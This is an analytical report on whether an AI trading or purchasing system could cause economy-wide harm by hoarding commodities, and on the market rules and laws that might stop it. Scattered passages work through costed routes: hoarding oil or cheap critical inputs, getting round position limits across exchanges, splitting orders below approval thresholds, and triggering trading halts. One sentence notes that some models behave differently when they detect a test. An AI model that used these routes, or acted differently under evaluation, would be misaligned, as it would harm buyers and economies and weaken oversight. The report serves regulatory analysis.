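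The simulated investors made a single choice about a single fund, whereas a portfolio manager chooses among many assets and has to respond as prices change. The Bank of England, the BIS and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, are building a simulated market that covers this broader task. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) compares portfolio managers based on language models with others that follow fixed rules, and examines which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. BIS says the plan includes testing the agents under market stress and testing ways to change their behaviour. Breeden raised the possibility of using this work to try writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives, so that their scores would count some of the harm they now leave out.

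## How large must the disturbance be before a whole economy suffers?

A run on one mutual fund or a corner in one metal can ruin the people directly involved but barely change national output. In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent that year, and described growth of about two per cent as close to a recession. Losing one per cent of output would bring growth down to roughly that level, so it is a reasonable threshold for damage to a whole economy.

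### From one industry's loss to GDP

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for small disturbances:

fall in GDP (%) ≈ sales share × fall in the industry's productivity (%)

An industry's sales share, or Domar weight, is its total sales divided by GDP. Total sales include sales to other firms, so the shares of all industries add up to more than 100 per cent.

Suppose GDP is $100 billion. Copper producers sell $2 billion of metal to wire makers, who sell $5 billion of wire to builders, who sell $30 billion of buildings to households. If copper becomes 10 per cent more expensive to produce, wire makers pay $0.2 billion more for it, which raises their costs by four per cent. Builders then pay $0.2 billion more for wire, which raises their costs by only 0.67 per cent. Households end up paying the extra $0.2 billion, or 0.2 per cent of GDP. This equals copper sales as a share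 of GDP, two per cent, multiplied by the 10 per cent cost increase.

Firms will also rearrange production, but when the change is small this reduces the loss by almost nothing, for the same reason that a carmaker loses almost nothing by doing without its last kilogram of copper. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains that the rule depends on perfect competition. Market power, taxes and borrowing limits can make it fail, just as they can turn a transfer into a real loss.

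A system that stores copper affects users much as a loss of supply would, but a buyer that uses what it buys may still raise GDP. For example, AI companies' purchases of memory chips have made phones too expensive for some people. Yet in October the IMF slightly raised its forecast for 2026 growth, largely because of AI investment, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

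### Why large losses cost more than the rule implies

Walmart and the American electricity industry each have sales of about four per cent of US GDP. Hulten's rule estimates the damage from a shock using the sales share before it, so losing a tenth of either should do equal damage, even though shoppers can replace Walmart far more easily than factories can replace electricity. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that the rule is only a first-order approximation, which is less accurate for large shocks because they change the sales share.

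When users can't replace an input, its price rises by more than its quantity falls, so they spend more on it in total. Each further unit lost is then worth more than the one before. A better estimate uses the average of the sales shares before and after:

fall in GDP (%) ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × fall in supply (%)

Suppose an input with a two per cent share loses 13 per cent of its supply. Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.26 per cent of GDP. If the price rises enough to push the share to eight per cent, the average share is five per cent and the loss is 0.65 per cent of GDP. The price has to rise to about 4.6 times its old level for the share to quadruple while the quantity falls by 13 per cent.

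The averaging works like the earlier valuation of lost use in the market of 100 million units, but here the goods are gone, so their whole value counts as a loss.

How far the share climbs depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something else when a price rises. At an elasticity of one, buyers spend the same fraction of their money on the input whatever its price, and Hulten's rule is exact for a shock of any size. At zero, they need inputs in fixed proportions, like wheels and axles. In their main simulation of the US economy, Baqaee and Farhi used 0.9 for households choosing between goods, 0.5 for firms choosing between labour and materials, and only 0.001 for firms choosing between one material and another.

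With these values, a large loss in oil and gas did much more damage than an equally large loss in retail, although the two industries had about the same sales share. Almost every industry uses oil and gas, and moving workers and materials into the industry does little to raise its output. Which industry's loss does more damage can also depend on the size of the shock. Construction has a larger sales share than oil and gas, so a small loss does more damage in construction, but a very large loss does more damage in oil and gas.

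Individual companies are different because customers can usually buy from a competitor. Baqaee and Farhi find that large losses at a single firm tend to do less damage than the rule implies. Buying out one copper mine's production is therefore a much smaller threat to the economy than taking the same fraction of the world's copper.

### Hubs and chains of suppliers

Random ups and downs in many small industries mostly cancel out. If 100 unconnected industries each have a one per cent sales share and output in each typically varies by 10 per cent, GDP typically varies by only one per cent. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Vasco Carvalho and colleagues showed that these changes can fail to cancel out when many industries buy from the same few suppliers. If one such supplier industry had a 30 per cent sales share, a typical 10 per cent fall in its output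 would by itself lower GDP by three per cent.

A single optimising system could cause losses in many markets at once, so that they would not average out, even if it did not affect a hub. If it took 10 per cent of the supply of ten inputs, each with a one per cent share of GDP, the losses would add up to one per cent of GDP even before any prices rose sharply.

The sales share already reflects how many industries buy from a supplier, directly or through others. Two economies with the same shares therefore suffer equally from a small shock, whatever their supply chains look like, but the loss from a large shock depends on those chains too. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) treats Hulten's rule as the long-run result, after workers and materials have moved to where they are needed. Before anyone can adjust, the loss can be much larger. In the copper example,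 if nobody could make do with less, 10 per cent less copper would mean 10 per cent less wire and 10 per cent fewer buildings. GDP would fall by three per cent, 15 times the long-run figure.

Keeping several suppliers for each part is the obvious protection, but *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) shows that complex economies can remain fragile even so. Suppose every product needs five inputs, and each firm has four possible suppliers for each of them. A supplier can deliver only if it can get its own five inputs and the link to its customer is working. The share of firms able to produce then depends on how reliable the links are:

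| Chance that each link works | Firms able to produce |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 68% | 86% |
| 67% | None |

Below about 68 per cent, each failure causes more than one further failure, and production collapses. The example is extreme because nobody in it holds stocks, repairs a broken link or finds a fifth supplier. Real supply chains have all three defences, but the example shows how a slightly larger disturbance could do far more damage.

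### Oil in the 1970s

The oil shocks of the 1970s were partly deliberate, because a group of exporting countries restricted supply to raise the price. Crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974, and peaked at $37 in 1980 after the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran. World spending on crude rose from 1.8 per cent of GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979.

Baqaee and Farhi estimated that by 1980 oil production was 13 per cent below its earlier trend. Multiplying that shortfall by oil's original share of world output gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output, while using the average of its shares before and after the shock gives 0.61 per cent. They acknowledge that the 13 per cent is open to dispute, but using the average share makes the estimated loss 2.6 times as large whatever the size of the shock.

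World economic growth fell from more than six per cent in 1973 to about two per cent in 1974 and less than one per cent in 1975. The oil shortage can't account for most of that slowdown. Many economists therefore look to other causes that made the slump worse, such as inflation, high interest rates and workers who could not quickly change jobs.

### Germany without Russian gas

Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The following month, Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* that immediately stopping Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 per cent. Gas purchases were then roughly one per cent of national spending. If 30 per cent of the gas disappeared and gas's share of spending rose to four per cent, the averaging formula would give a GDP loss of 0.75 per cent.

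Others expected far larger losses. Germany's central bank warned of up to five per cent, and the economist Tom Krebs of up to 12. Industry leaders argued that a gas shortage would shut down chemical plants and then every factory that used their products. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not really work.

Russia cut gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. The German economy still grew over the full year, and it shrank by less than one per cent in 2023. Germany used roughly a fifth less gas than usual in the winter after the cutoff. Some chemical companies imported ammonia instead of making it, which takes a lot of gas, so the factories that needed ammonia kept running.

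The outcome supports the lower forecasts, but conditions were easier than those forecasts assumed. The gas stopped five months later than the forecasters had expected, which gave Germany time to fill its storage. The winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to protect households and firms. Germany also moved some of the shortage abroad by outbidding poorer importers, such as Pakistan, for liquefied gas. Output in the industries that use the most energy has stayed well below its earlier level.

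### The Hormuz closure of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has disrupted more oil than any earlier shock. Before the war, about 20 million barrels a day, a quarter of the oil that moves by sea, passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Gulf producers sent some of it by other routes. According to Business Today's *IMF flags prolonged economic fallout from Middle East war* (2026), countries outside the Gulf produced an extra 2 million barrels a day, and another 4 million came from stockpiles. Users still had to cut consumption by about 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter.

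The IMF estimated that the closure would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had found other supplies, and that these responses reduced the loss to about 0.3 points (Global Times, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). So with the usual responses working, even the largest energy shock on record reached only about a third of the one per cent mark.

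The averaging formula gives a loss about a third as large as the IMF's. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel for the year, up from about $68 in 2025. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels a day and produces about $120 trillion a year, so oil's sales share rises from about 2.2 to 2.9 per cent. If users went without four per cent of their oil on average over the year, the loss would be 0.1 per cent of world output. The IMF's figure also reflects damage to gas production and other business in the Gulf, and the effects of inflation and higher interest rates.

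A disturbance can cause a crisis in dozens of countries without causing a world recession. The loss in this case fell unevenly, which world totals don't show. Business Standard reports that the IMF expects output to fall by about 16 per cent in Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar, and to grow by 2.3 per cent in the United States, unchanged from its July forecast. In *Global Economy Endures War Shock—So Far* (2026), Georgieva, the head of the IMF, reported that petrol had become about 50 per cent more expensive in Lesotho, Rwanda and Tanzania, and that Ethiopia, Malawi and Zambia were short of fuel. Fertiliser and food prices rose too.

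Stocks were the largest source of extra oil in the second quarter, and they can be used only once. China alone held an estimated 1.17 billion barrels, according to Khaleej Times' *Why isn't oil above $100 despite supply disruptions?* (2026). By October the IMF was warning that world inventories were close to levels at which prices could jump. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store, is now at its lowest since records began in 1982. A second shock of the same size would therefore probably do more harm than this one.

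But time also helps users and rival producers. Business Today's *Brent crude could ease to $80 as oil supplies recover from disruptions* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that demand for oil exceeded supply by 7.2 million barrels a day in March and by only 0.3 million in September. A shortage is most dangerous after stocks have run down and before new supply arrives.

### How debt enlarges the loss

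The IMF's April analysis describes three ways an energy shock spreads through an economy. Higher prices directly reduce what people can buy and firms can produce. Workers and firms then try to recover their losses through higher wages and prices, which may lead central banks to raise interest rates. Finally, investors may sell risky assets, which makes borrowing more expensive even for businesses that use little oil.

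Debt makes the last of these channels more powerful. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own money, borrows $90 billion and buys $100 billion of bonds. Its lenders allow it to hold no more than $10 of bonds for each dollar of its own. If the bonds lose one per cent of their value, they are worth $99 billion and the fund has only $9 billion of its own left. It can then hold only $90 billion of bonds, so it must sell $9 billion. If those sales lower the price by another half a per cent, the fund loses a further $450 million and has to sell again. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 1.9 per cent. If the fund held $20 of bonds for each dollar of its own, the same initial one per cent fall would grow to about four per cent.

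In the autumn of 2026, hedge funds that had borrowed to buy government bonds were forced to sell. The Bank of England reported that their selling had contributed to a rise in the French government's borrowing costs. The disruption hardly spread to other bond markets. Because many funds hold similar positions in several countries, the Bank is concerned that they could all sell at once in a severe crisis, and that the banks that lend to them could lose money.

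In the 2008 financial crisis, losses of a few hundred billion dollars on American mortgages led to a worldwide recession because banks and funds had borrowed heavily against those mortgages. No essential input was missing, and Hulten's rule would not have predicted the recession because it accounts for lost production but not for who owes money to whom.

Manufacturers' debts can also spread losses along supply chains. If a carmaker fails owing $5 million to a parts maker that has only $3 million in savings, the parts maker fails too. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models these chains of defaults in an economy where firms can't adjust quickly. In that economy, a loss in one industry, such as semiconductors, can do more damage than Hulten's rule implies, although the rule holds again in the long run.

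Some of the damage can outlast the price rise. Baqaee describes research that found Belgian manufacturers' costs per unit rose by about 0.3 per cent for each one per cent of their suppliers that disappeared. The increase was still there three years later. If expensive copper bankrupted five per cent of a manufacturer's suppliers, its costs might therefore stay about 1.5 per cent higher after copper became cheap again.

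### What it would cost to withhold oil

Suppose an AI system tried to cause a comparable shortage by buying and storing 10 million barrels of oil a day for 90 days, or 900 million barrels in total. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was close to $95 a barrel in early December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026). At that price, the oil would cost about $86 billion, but the purchases would push the price up. If they raised it by 40 per cent, roughly the rise that the IMF expects for the whole of 2026, the oil would cost about $120 billion.

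The system would also need somewhere to store the oil. The US reserve can hold about 714 million barrels, but the government controls it. The largest oil tankers carry about 2 million barrels each, so storing everything at sea would take 450 of them, around half the world's fleet. Shipping companies and governments would notice anyone hiring that many ships.

The damage would still fall well short of one per cent of world output. In the second quarter of 2026, oil supply fell short by 11 million barrels a day. Users gave up 5 million of those barrels, and extra production and stocks covered the rest. Now that stocks are low, users might have to give up about 7 million of the 10 million barrels a day that the system bought. Over 90 days, they would lose less than two per cent of a year's oil. If oil sales equal three per cent of world output, that loss would cost about 0.05 per cent of world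 output. If the total damage were three times as large, as in the IMF's estimate for 2026, it would be about 0.15 per cent.

If oil sales averaged five per cent of world output, a shortage of oil alone would reduce that output by one per cent only if users went without a fifth of their oil for a year. That is about 7.5 billion barrels, worth more than $700 billion even at today's price. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has about $2 trillion, but its rules don't allow it to stockpile crude oil. The largest hedge funds manage roughly $100 billion or less.

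If banks lent a fund 80 per cent of the cost of the 90-day plan, it would need only $24 billion of its own money. But a 20 per cent fall in the oil price would then wipe out that whole stake. A similar dependence on loans ruined the Hunt brothers.

The plan also needs a linked position to pay for it. In the earlier example of a physical good, the most profitable purchase was half the size of that position, so buying 900 million barrels would make sense only with contracts on about 1.8 billion. All outstanding Brent futures usually cover two to three billion barrels, so the system would need to hold most of those contracts.

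Governments and oil companies need to replace the stocks used up during the war. Bank of America expects this slower buying for storage to add $10 to $20 to the price of a barrel of crude in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Oil jumps as Mideast attacks loom over warnings of 2027 surplus* (2026). That would be expensive for importers, but much less so than the 2026 shock.

Capital is less of an obstacle when the harm is a by-product of ordinary business spending. Companies building AI data centres already spend several hundred billion dollars a year, and they don't need to store or resell what they buy. An AI system that managed such a budget could buy a large share of the supply of an input without speculating.

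### Small inputs that many products need

Some inputs cost little in total but are hard to do without. Magnets made with rare-earth metals go into car motors, wind turbines and weapons, and a few countries mine and refine nearly all the metals. In its April analysis, the IMF found that losing rare-earth supplies would cause sizeable losses of output. In May 2025, after China began requiring export licences for some rare earths, Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it could not get enough magnets.

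Carmakers had already been through a larger shortage in 2021, when they could not get enough chips, partly because makers of laptops and games consoles had taken up factory capacity. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cut carmakers' output by 7.7 million vehicles and their sales by $210 billion that year. No one had planned the shortage, and many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars each.

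Suppose an input has worldwide sales of $6 billion a year, or 0.005 per cent of world GDP, and products worth $1 trillion a year can't be made without it. By Hulten's rule, losing half the supply for three months would reduce output by $750 million. But if nobody had stocks or a substitute, production worth $125 billion would stop, about 0.1 per cent of a year's world output. An AI system could buy that half of the supply for $7.5 billion even if it had to pay ten times the normal price. It could therefore do damage of the same order as the oil plan with a sixteenth of the money.

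But a profit-seeking system would have little reason to leave the factories idle. A manufacturer that loses $1,000 of output for lack of a $1 part will pay far more than $1 to get it. The hoarder makes more by selling the goods at an extortionate price than by keeping them, and most of the harm then becomes a transfer of money from manufacturers to the hoarder. Production stops for long only if the two sides fail to agree, if manufacturers run out of credit, or if the system gains more from the stoppage than from any sale, for example because it has bet heavily on a fall in carmakers' shares.

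Manufacturers can also stockpile several months' supply at little cost, because these inputs are cheap compared with the products that need them. Engineers can often design a replacement within a year or two. Much of the supply is already promised under long-term contracts, so a newcomer may be unable to buy half of it at any price. To cause a disturbance as large as one per cent of world output, a system would probably have to take several of these inputs at once, from industries that had not stocked up.

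For oil, the main obstacle to such a plan is the amount of capital it needs. For small inputs, it is keeping the shortage going for long enough:

| Condition | The economy suffers more when | Oil, December 2026 | A critical input with $6 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales share | It is large, or rises steeply with the price | About 3% of world GDP | 0.005% before a shortage |
| Substitutes | Users cannot switch | Few within months, more over several years | Often none until engineers redesign the product |
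| Stocks | They are low | Badly depleted | Cheap to build up, but many firms hold little |
| Duration | The shortage outlasts the stocks | Months, until other producers expand | Months, until users redesign or new suppliers open |
| Debt | Users have thin margins, or investors must sell | Poor importers and indebted funds are exposed | Small parts makers may fail first |
| Capital needed | One buyer can afford it | About $120 billion for 90 days | Under $10 billion for half of 90 days' supply |

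## What in markets and in law would stop such a system?

A fund that tried the 90-day oil plan with borrowed money would have to satisfy its brokers and lenders long before a regulator got involved. They demand margin, which is cash or other security that protects them if a trader cannot pay. A futures trader posts some margin when opening a position and more whenever the price moves against the trader. This margin goes to a clearing house, a company that acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, and so bears the loss if either side fails to pay.

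### Margin restrains the losing side

Suppose a system in the market of 100 million units at $10 holds futures on 20 million units and has deposited 10 per cent of their value, or $20 million, with its broker. If unrelated news lowers the price by 50 cents, the system owes another $10 million, usually by the next day. If it has spent its cash on goods and storage, it may be unable to pay, and the broker can then sell the futures at a loss.

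Margin gives much less protection once the plan is working. If the system's purchases raise the price to $12, most futures exchanges credit it with $40 million, which it can spend on more goods. (The Hunts similarly borrowed against silver as its price rose.) The traders who sold the futures must pay that $40 million. Those who can't have to buy their contracts back, which pushes the price up further in what is called a short squeeze.

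The London Metal Exchange had a short squeeze in nickel in March 2022, shortly after Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine. Several companies, including the Chinese metals group Tsingshan, held large positions that lost money when nickel rose. Other traders heard rumours of this and bought nickel, expecting that these companies would soon need it at almost any price. The figures below come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024).

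| March 2022 | Price per tonne, for delivery in three months | Margin demanded, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 | $28,919 at the close | 2.6 |
| Monday 7 | $48,078 at the close | 7.05 |
| Tuesday 8 | $101,365 at 6:08 a.m. | 19.75 (calculated, never collected) |

The first two demands were records. Three of the firms that deal directly with the clearing house paid late on the Monday, and on the Tuesday the clearing house expected at least five to default. It would then have had to buy nickel to close their positions, which would have raised the price and caused more defaults. Its chief executive said this could be described as a "death spiral".

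Margin exists to protect the clearing house, and in this case it added to the pressure on prices. It also has no effect on a data-centre company that buys copper with its own money.

### Limits on contracts, but not on copper

A position limit caps the net position one participant can hold in a contract. In the profit formula for linked positions, the maximum profit rises with the square of the contract's size, so a cap can reduce it sharply. If an exchange limited the system to contracts on 5 million units instead of 20 million, its most profitable purchase would also fall to 5 million units. The price would rise by 50 cents instead of $2, and the profit would drop from $20 million to $1.25 million. But if the system could hold the maximum on each of four exchanges, it would again have contracts on 20 million units and could make $20 million.

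British exchanges have set these limits themselves since 6 July 2026, within a framework set out in the FCA's *Reforming the commodity derivatives regulatory framework* (2025). The limits apply only to contracts in which disorder would do the most damage. There are 14 of these, including aluminium and tin, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority policy statement* (2025). Companies that produce or use a commodity can get an exemption for contracts that hedge their business risks. An AI system that ran a manufacturer might therefore be able to hold a larger position than one that ran a fund.

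The LME also has a rule aimed at corners, which it made permanent in March 2026. The rule compares each trader's contracts for delivery in the near future with the metal in the exchange's warehouses. A trader whose position is large by this measure must offer to lend metal to others at a capped price, by selling it for an early date and buying it back for a later one. Once the position reaches 150 per cent of the stock, the trader can't add to it. Previously, the exchange dealt with such positions case by case and sometimes directed traders to reduce them, according to the LME's *Amendment to Lending Rules* (2025).

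The rule counts only metal registered with the exchange. Some traders warned that this gives large holders a reason to take metal off the register, where nobody else can see whether it is available. The exchange replied that it cannot reliably identify who owns unregistered metal. The LME's *Decision Notice on Amendment to Lending Rules* (2026) adds that withdrawing metal for the sole purpose of creating a shortage would break the exchange's rules and the law on market abuse. A system that also had a use for the metal could argue that creating a shortage was not its sole purpose.

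These limits don't apply to ordinary purchases. A company can buy as much copper as mines will sell it, or as many memory chips as factories can make, and store it all, so the limits would do nothing about the by-product case. They would restrain the copper fund only through its contract, and not at all if its linked position were a bet against carmakers' shares.

### What each supervisor can see

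Exchanges and regulators look for suspicious combinations of trades, but each sees mainly its own market. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and FERC oversees wholesale power. No market supervisor tracks who is buying up memory chips. If a system hoarded copper, held copper futures and bet against a carmaker's shares, its trades would be split between two of these agencies, and neither routinely collects the warehouse records that would show the hoard.

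Another gap is that exchanges have limited information about contracts that two parties make directly with each other. Tsingshan had built up its nickel position through such contracts, so the LME could not see the details. Fastmarkets' *LME nickel verdict shows the rules matter* reports that the LME had for many years pressed its members for more information about them. The FCA now requires exchanges to have the power to collect this information. Even so, the LME said in February 2026 that it could not assess the whole of this market, and that non-member traders had no way to report such positions to it directly.

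Even a single regulator with authority over both markets may be slow, as the Jane Street case showed. AI could help supervisors by searching records from many markets for links that no analyst would think to check. European and British firms must already identify the algorithm behind a trade when they report it to regulators, which should make it easier to connect one system's trades. But these reports cover financial instruments, so they would not include the purchase of a shipload of copper.

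### Slowing the price down

A plan that moves a price quickly runs into the exchange's automatic controls. In 2022 the LME had price bands, which rejected any order too far from the current price unless the trader confirmed that it was not a mistake. At about 4:49 a.m. on 8 March, with nickel at around $60,000, staff suspended the bands because the orders outside them were genuine.

The FCA later fined the exchange £9.2 million for inadequate controls. Only relatively junior staff were on duty that night, and they did not alert senior managers. Their training covered only mistaken trades and rogue algorithms as causes of a disorderly market. The exchange's chief executive woke at about 5:30 and had decided by 5:50 that the market was disorderly, but trading did not stop until 8:15, two hours after the peak. Staff with the same training could also miss the disorder caused by an AI system that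 buys to raise a price, because its orders would be genuine too.

The exchange has since limited daily price moves to 15 per cent, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025). Under that limit, Monday's 69 per cent rise would have taken at least four days, giving banks and traders time to find money or metal. But a price can still double in five days, and a system that raised the price of copper by 20 per cent over two months would never reach the limit.

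### The cancelled nickel trades

After stopping trade in nickel, the exchange still had to decide what to do about the trades made that morning. If they stood at their agreed prices, and the clearing house used those prices to calculate margin, its members would owe $19.75 billion. If it used Monday's closing price instead, they would owe only $570 million. The clearing house refused this option because it would not have held enough security for the risks it was taking. Changing the prices of the trades would have bound people to deals they had never made. The exchange therefore cancelled every nickel trade since midnight, worth about $12 billion according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. The nickel market stayed shut until 16 March.

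The hedge fund Elliott had bet on a rise in nickel the year before and sold during the spike. It said the cancellation of trades cost it $456 million, and both Elliott and Jane Street sued the London Metal Exchange (LME). The High Court ruled for the exchange in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in 2024. British law requires an exchange to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases, and all its traders had accepted rules that included this power. The judges held that the exchange did not need to know why the price had risen, or to consult the traders who would lose. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases (the LME's *Judicial review*).

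This power can be used without proof that anyone did wrong, which makes it useful against AI systems, whose reasons may be hard to establish. It also makes such plans less attractive in advance. Suppose the copper fund's system expects an even chance that the exchange will cancel its contract. The system then values the contract at half as much when planning, so it buys 10 million units instead of 20 million and expects to make $5 million instead of $20 million.

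When an exchange cancels trades, honest traders can lose their profits too. After the first ruling, Elliott said the judgment raised fundamental questions about whether trades in Britain are certain before they settle, according to *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023). An exchange that often cancelled trades would drive away the people who use it to hedge. An exchange can also cancel only its own trades, so this power would not have released any copper from a warehouse.

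### Is harm that nobody intended an offence?

A plan that gets past all these barriers may still be illegal, and the prospect of a penalty may deter the firm that runs the system. In the United States, the traditional offence of manipulating a commodity price has four elements: the accused was able to influence the price, an artificial price existed, the accused caused it, and the accused specifically intended to do so. An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand.

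Manipulation is hard to prove because the law requires intent. By one commissioner's count, the CFTC won only one contested manipulation case in its first 35 years. In 2018 a New York judge cleared the trading firm DRW, which held a large position in a thinly traded interest-rate contract and had placed bids that raised the contract's daily settlement price. The judge accepted that DRW thought the contract was underpriced and was willing to trade at the prices it bid. Proving manipulation therefore takes more than showing that a trader held a linked position and that the price moved in the trader's favour.

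Rule 180.1, a broader rule adopted in 2011, covers reckless as well as intentional conduct and does not require proof of an artificial price. Recklessness means falling so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing. A firm that let an untested learning system trade in a small market might meet that description.

But the rule is about deception. In 2015 a Chicago court considered the CFTC's claim that the food company Kraft had bought $90 million of wheat futures with no plan to use the wheat. The agency said Kraft wanted sellers of physical wheat to think it was well supplied, so that they would lower their prices. The court held that the rule required fraud, and let the case continue because the purchases could have misled people about what Kraft needed. Kraft later settled for $16 million. The rule probably wouldn't cover a system that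 bought a great deal of copper without misleading anyone.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, of which Britain has kept its own version, puts more weight on effects. It prohibits trades that give, or are likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. It also applies to purchases of a physical commodity if they affect the price of a derivative. Regulators can fine a firm without showing that anyone meant to manipulate the market, although EU law requires intent for the most serious criminal charges. Purpose still matters somewhat, because a firm can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice the regulator accepts.

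Companies break competition law if they agree to fix prices, but generally not if each decides independently to keep prices high. Pricing programs that learn to collude without communicating, like those of Calvano and colleagues, could therefore be legal. A company can break the European rules on dominant companies without intending to, but those rules apply only if it has a large share of a market.

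The closest American ruling makes it hard to win a case against a company for buying up inputs. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, bought about 65 per cent of the alder logs in the Pacific Northwest, and a rival sawmill that went out of business accused it of overpaying to keep logs from competitors. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiff in such a case must prove that the buyer paid so much that it sold its own products at a loss, and that it would probably recover the loss later. The company in the earlier example of overbuying never sold at a loss, so it would probably not be liable under this rule.

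Applied to the two imaginary copper buyers, the rules give these results:

| Rule | What the authorities must show | Data centre that uses the copper | Fund that buys copper to raise its contract's payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on manipulation | Intent to create an artificial price | Legal | Illegal, if they can prove someone's intent |
| US Rule 180.1 | Deception, at least reckless | Legal | Illegal only if the purchases misled others |
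| EU and UK market abuse rules | A false signal or artificial price | Probably legal | Probably illegal |
| Competition law | An agreement, or misuse of market power | Legal in most cases | Legal unless the fund controls much of the market |

All four leave the data centre alone in ordinary circumstances, so the law gives builders and carmakers no protection from by-product harm.

### When does a program intend something?

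Prosecutors have usually proved intent in algorithmic trading from what people told their programmers. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person a US jury convicted of spoofing, after a programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders to act as decoys. If a system worked out its own strategy, there would be no such instruction. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl argue that laws could then fail if they depend on a human state of mind, or on tracing a harm back to a human decision.

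One response, which Hal Ashton takes in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2021), is to define intent so that investigators can test a program for it. A program cannot commit a crime, because it is not a legal person, but Ashton argues that its intentions may still help a court judge how far its owner was complicit. The definitions separate results a program aims at from side effects it foresees as almost certain. English criminal law makes a similar distinction, and a jury may find that someone intended a result they knew was virtually certain.

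Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues offer a practical test for intent in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, a system intended a result if it would have had no reason to act as it did were that result already guaranteed. Suppose the price were certain to reach $12 whatever the copper fund's system did. Its contract would pay $40 million anyway, and buying copper would only lose money, so the system would not buy. It therefore bought copper to raise the price. The data centre's system would still buy, because it needs the copper. The test thus gives the law a way to use the distinction between a means and a by-product.

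Ward and colleagues showed that they could infer intentions from the behaviour of reinforcement learning programs and language models, without examining their internal workings. An investigator could run a copy of a trading system in a simulator and hold the price fixed. But the result would depend on how accurate the simulator was. A system that had kept learning might also have changed since it made the trades, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. If the system also needed some of the copper, the investigator could instead compare its purchases with and without the contract, as in the proposed test with several industries.

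The law would go too far if it treated every foreseen side effect as intended. Any competent purchasing system can predict that a very large order will raise the price, so ordinary business would look like manipulation unless the legal definition also required an artificial price.

### Who answers for it?

Even if a court accepted that a system had planned to raise a price, it would still have to decide who was responsible. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a chain in which a developer trains the model, other companies adapt it, and a user, such as an investment firm, sets its goal. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the firm will use it, and the firm may not know those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the user mainly responsible and giving the others a share of responsibility that reflects what they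 knew and controlled.

Reed and colleagues explain that a firm's liability for what its agents or machines do depends on which risks it could foresee and what precautions it took. They think this approach may become unworkable for systems that act unpredictably. But it is becoming harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen market manipulation, because the Bank of England has published a warning about it.

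Requiring a person to approve each action would restore a clear line of responsibility, but Breeden considers this unlikely to be realistic for everything an agent does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the US Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August 2026, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier discusses a compromise in which a person approves only actions above a certain size. If the threshold is too high, the system acts unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, people approve requests without reading them. A system could also stay below the threshold by splitting a purchase into many small orders, unless the threshold applied to its total holdings. And someone who approves a plan they cannot understand takes on the liability without gaining control. Brunnermeier therefore also raises the possibility of attaching liability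 to outcomes and making firms prove their innocence, at least for collusion. If such a rule applied to every price rise, it would also catch a firm like DRW, or a data centre with a real need for copper.

### Could regulators switch off AI trading?

In Britain and the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must already be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In June 2026 Breeden asked whether markets also need a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England has not adopted the idea. In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee had criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

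Brunnermeier argues that such switches are "partly an illusion" because AI agents can predict people but people cannot predict or interpret the agents, a situation Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding. Agents that knew the rule for a trading halt could trigger one to shut out a rival, or take positions that would gain when trading resumed. A known threshold can also bring on a halt, because traders rush to sell before the market closes.

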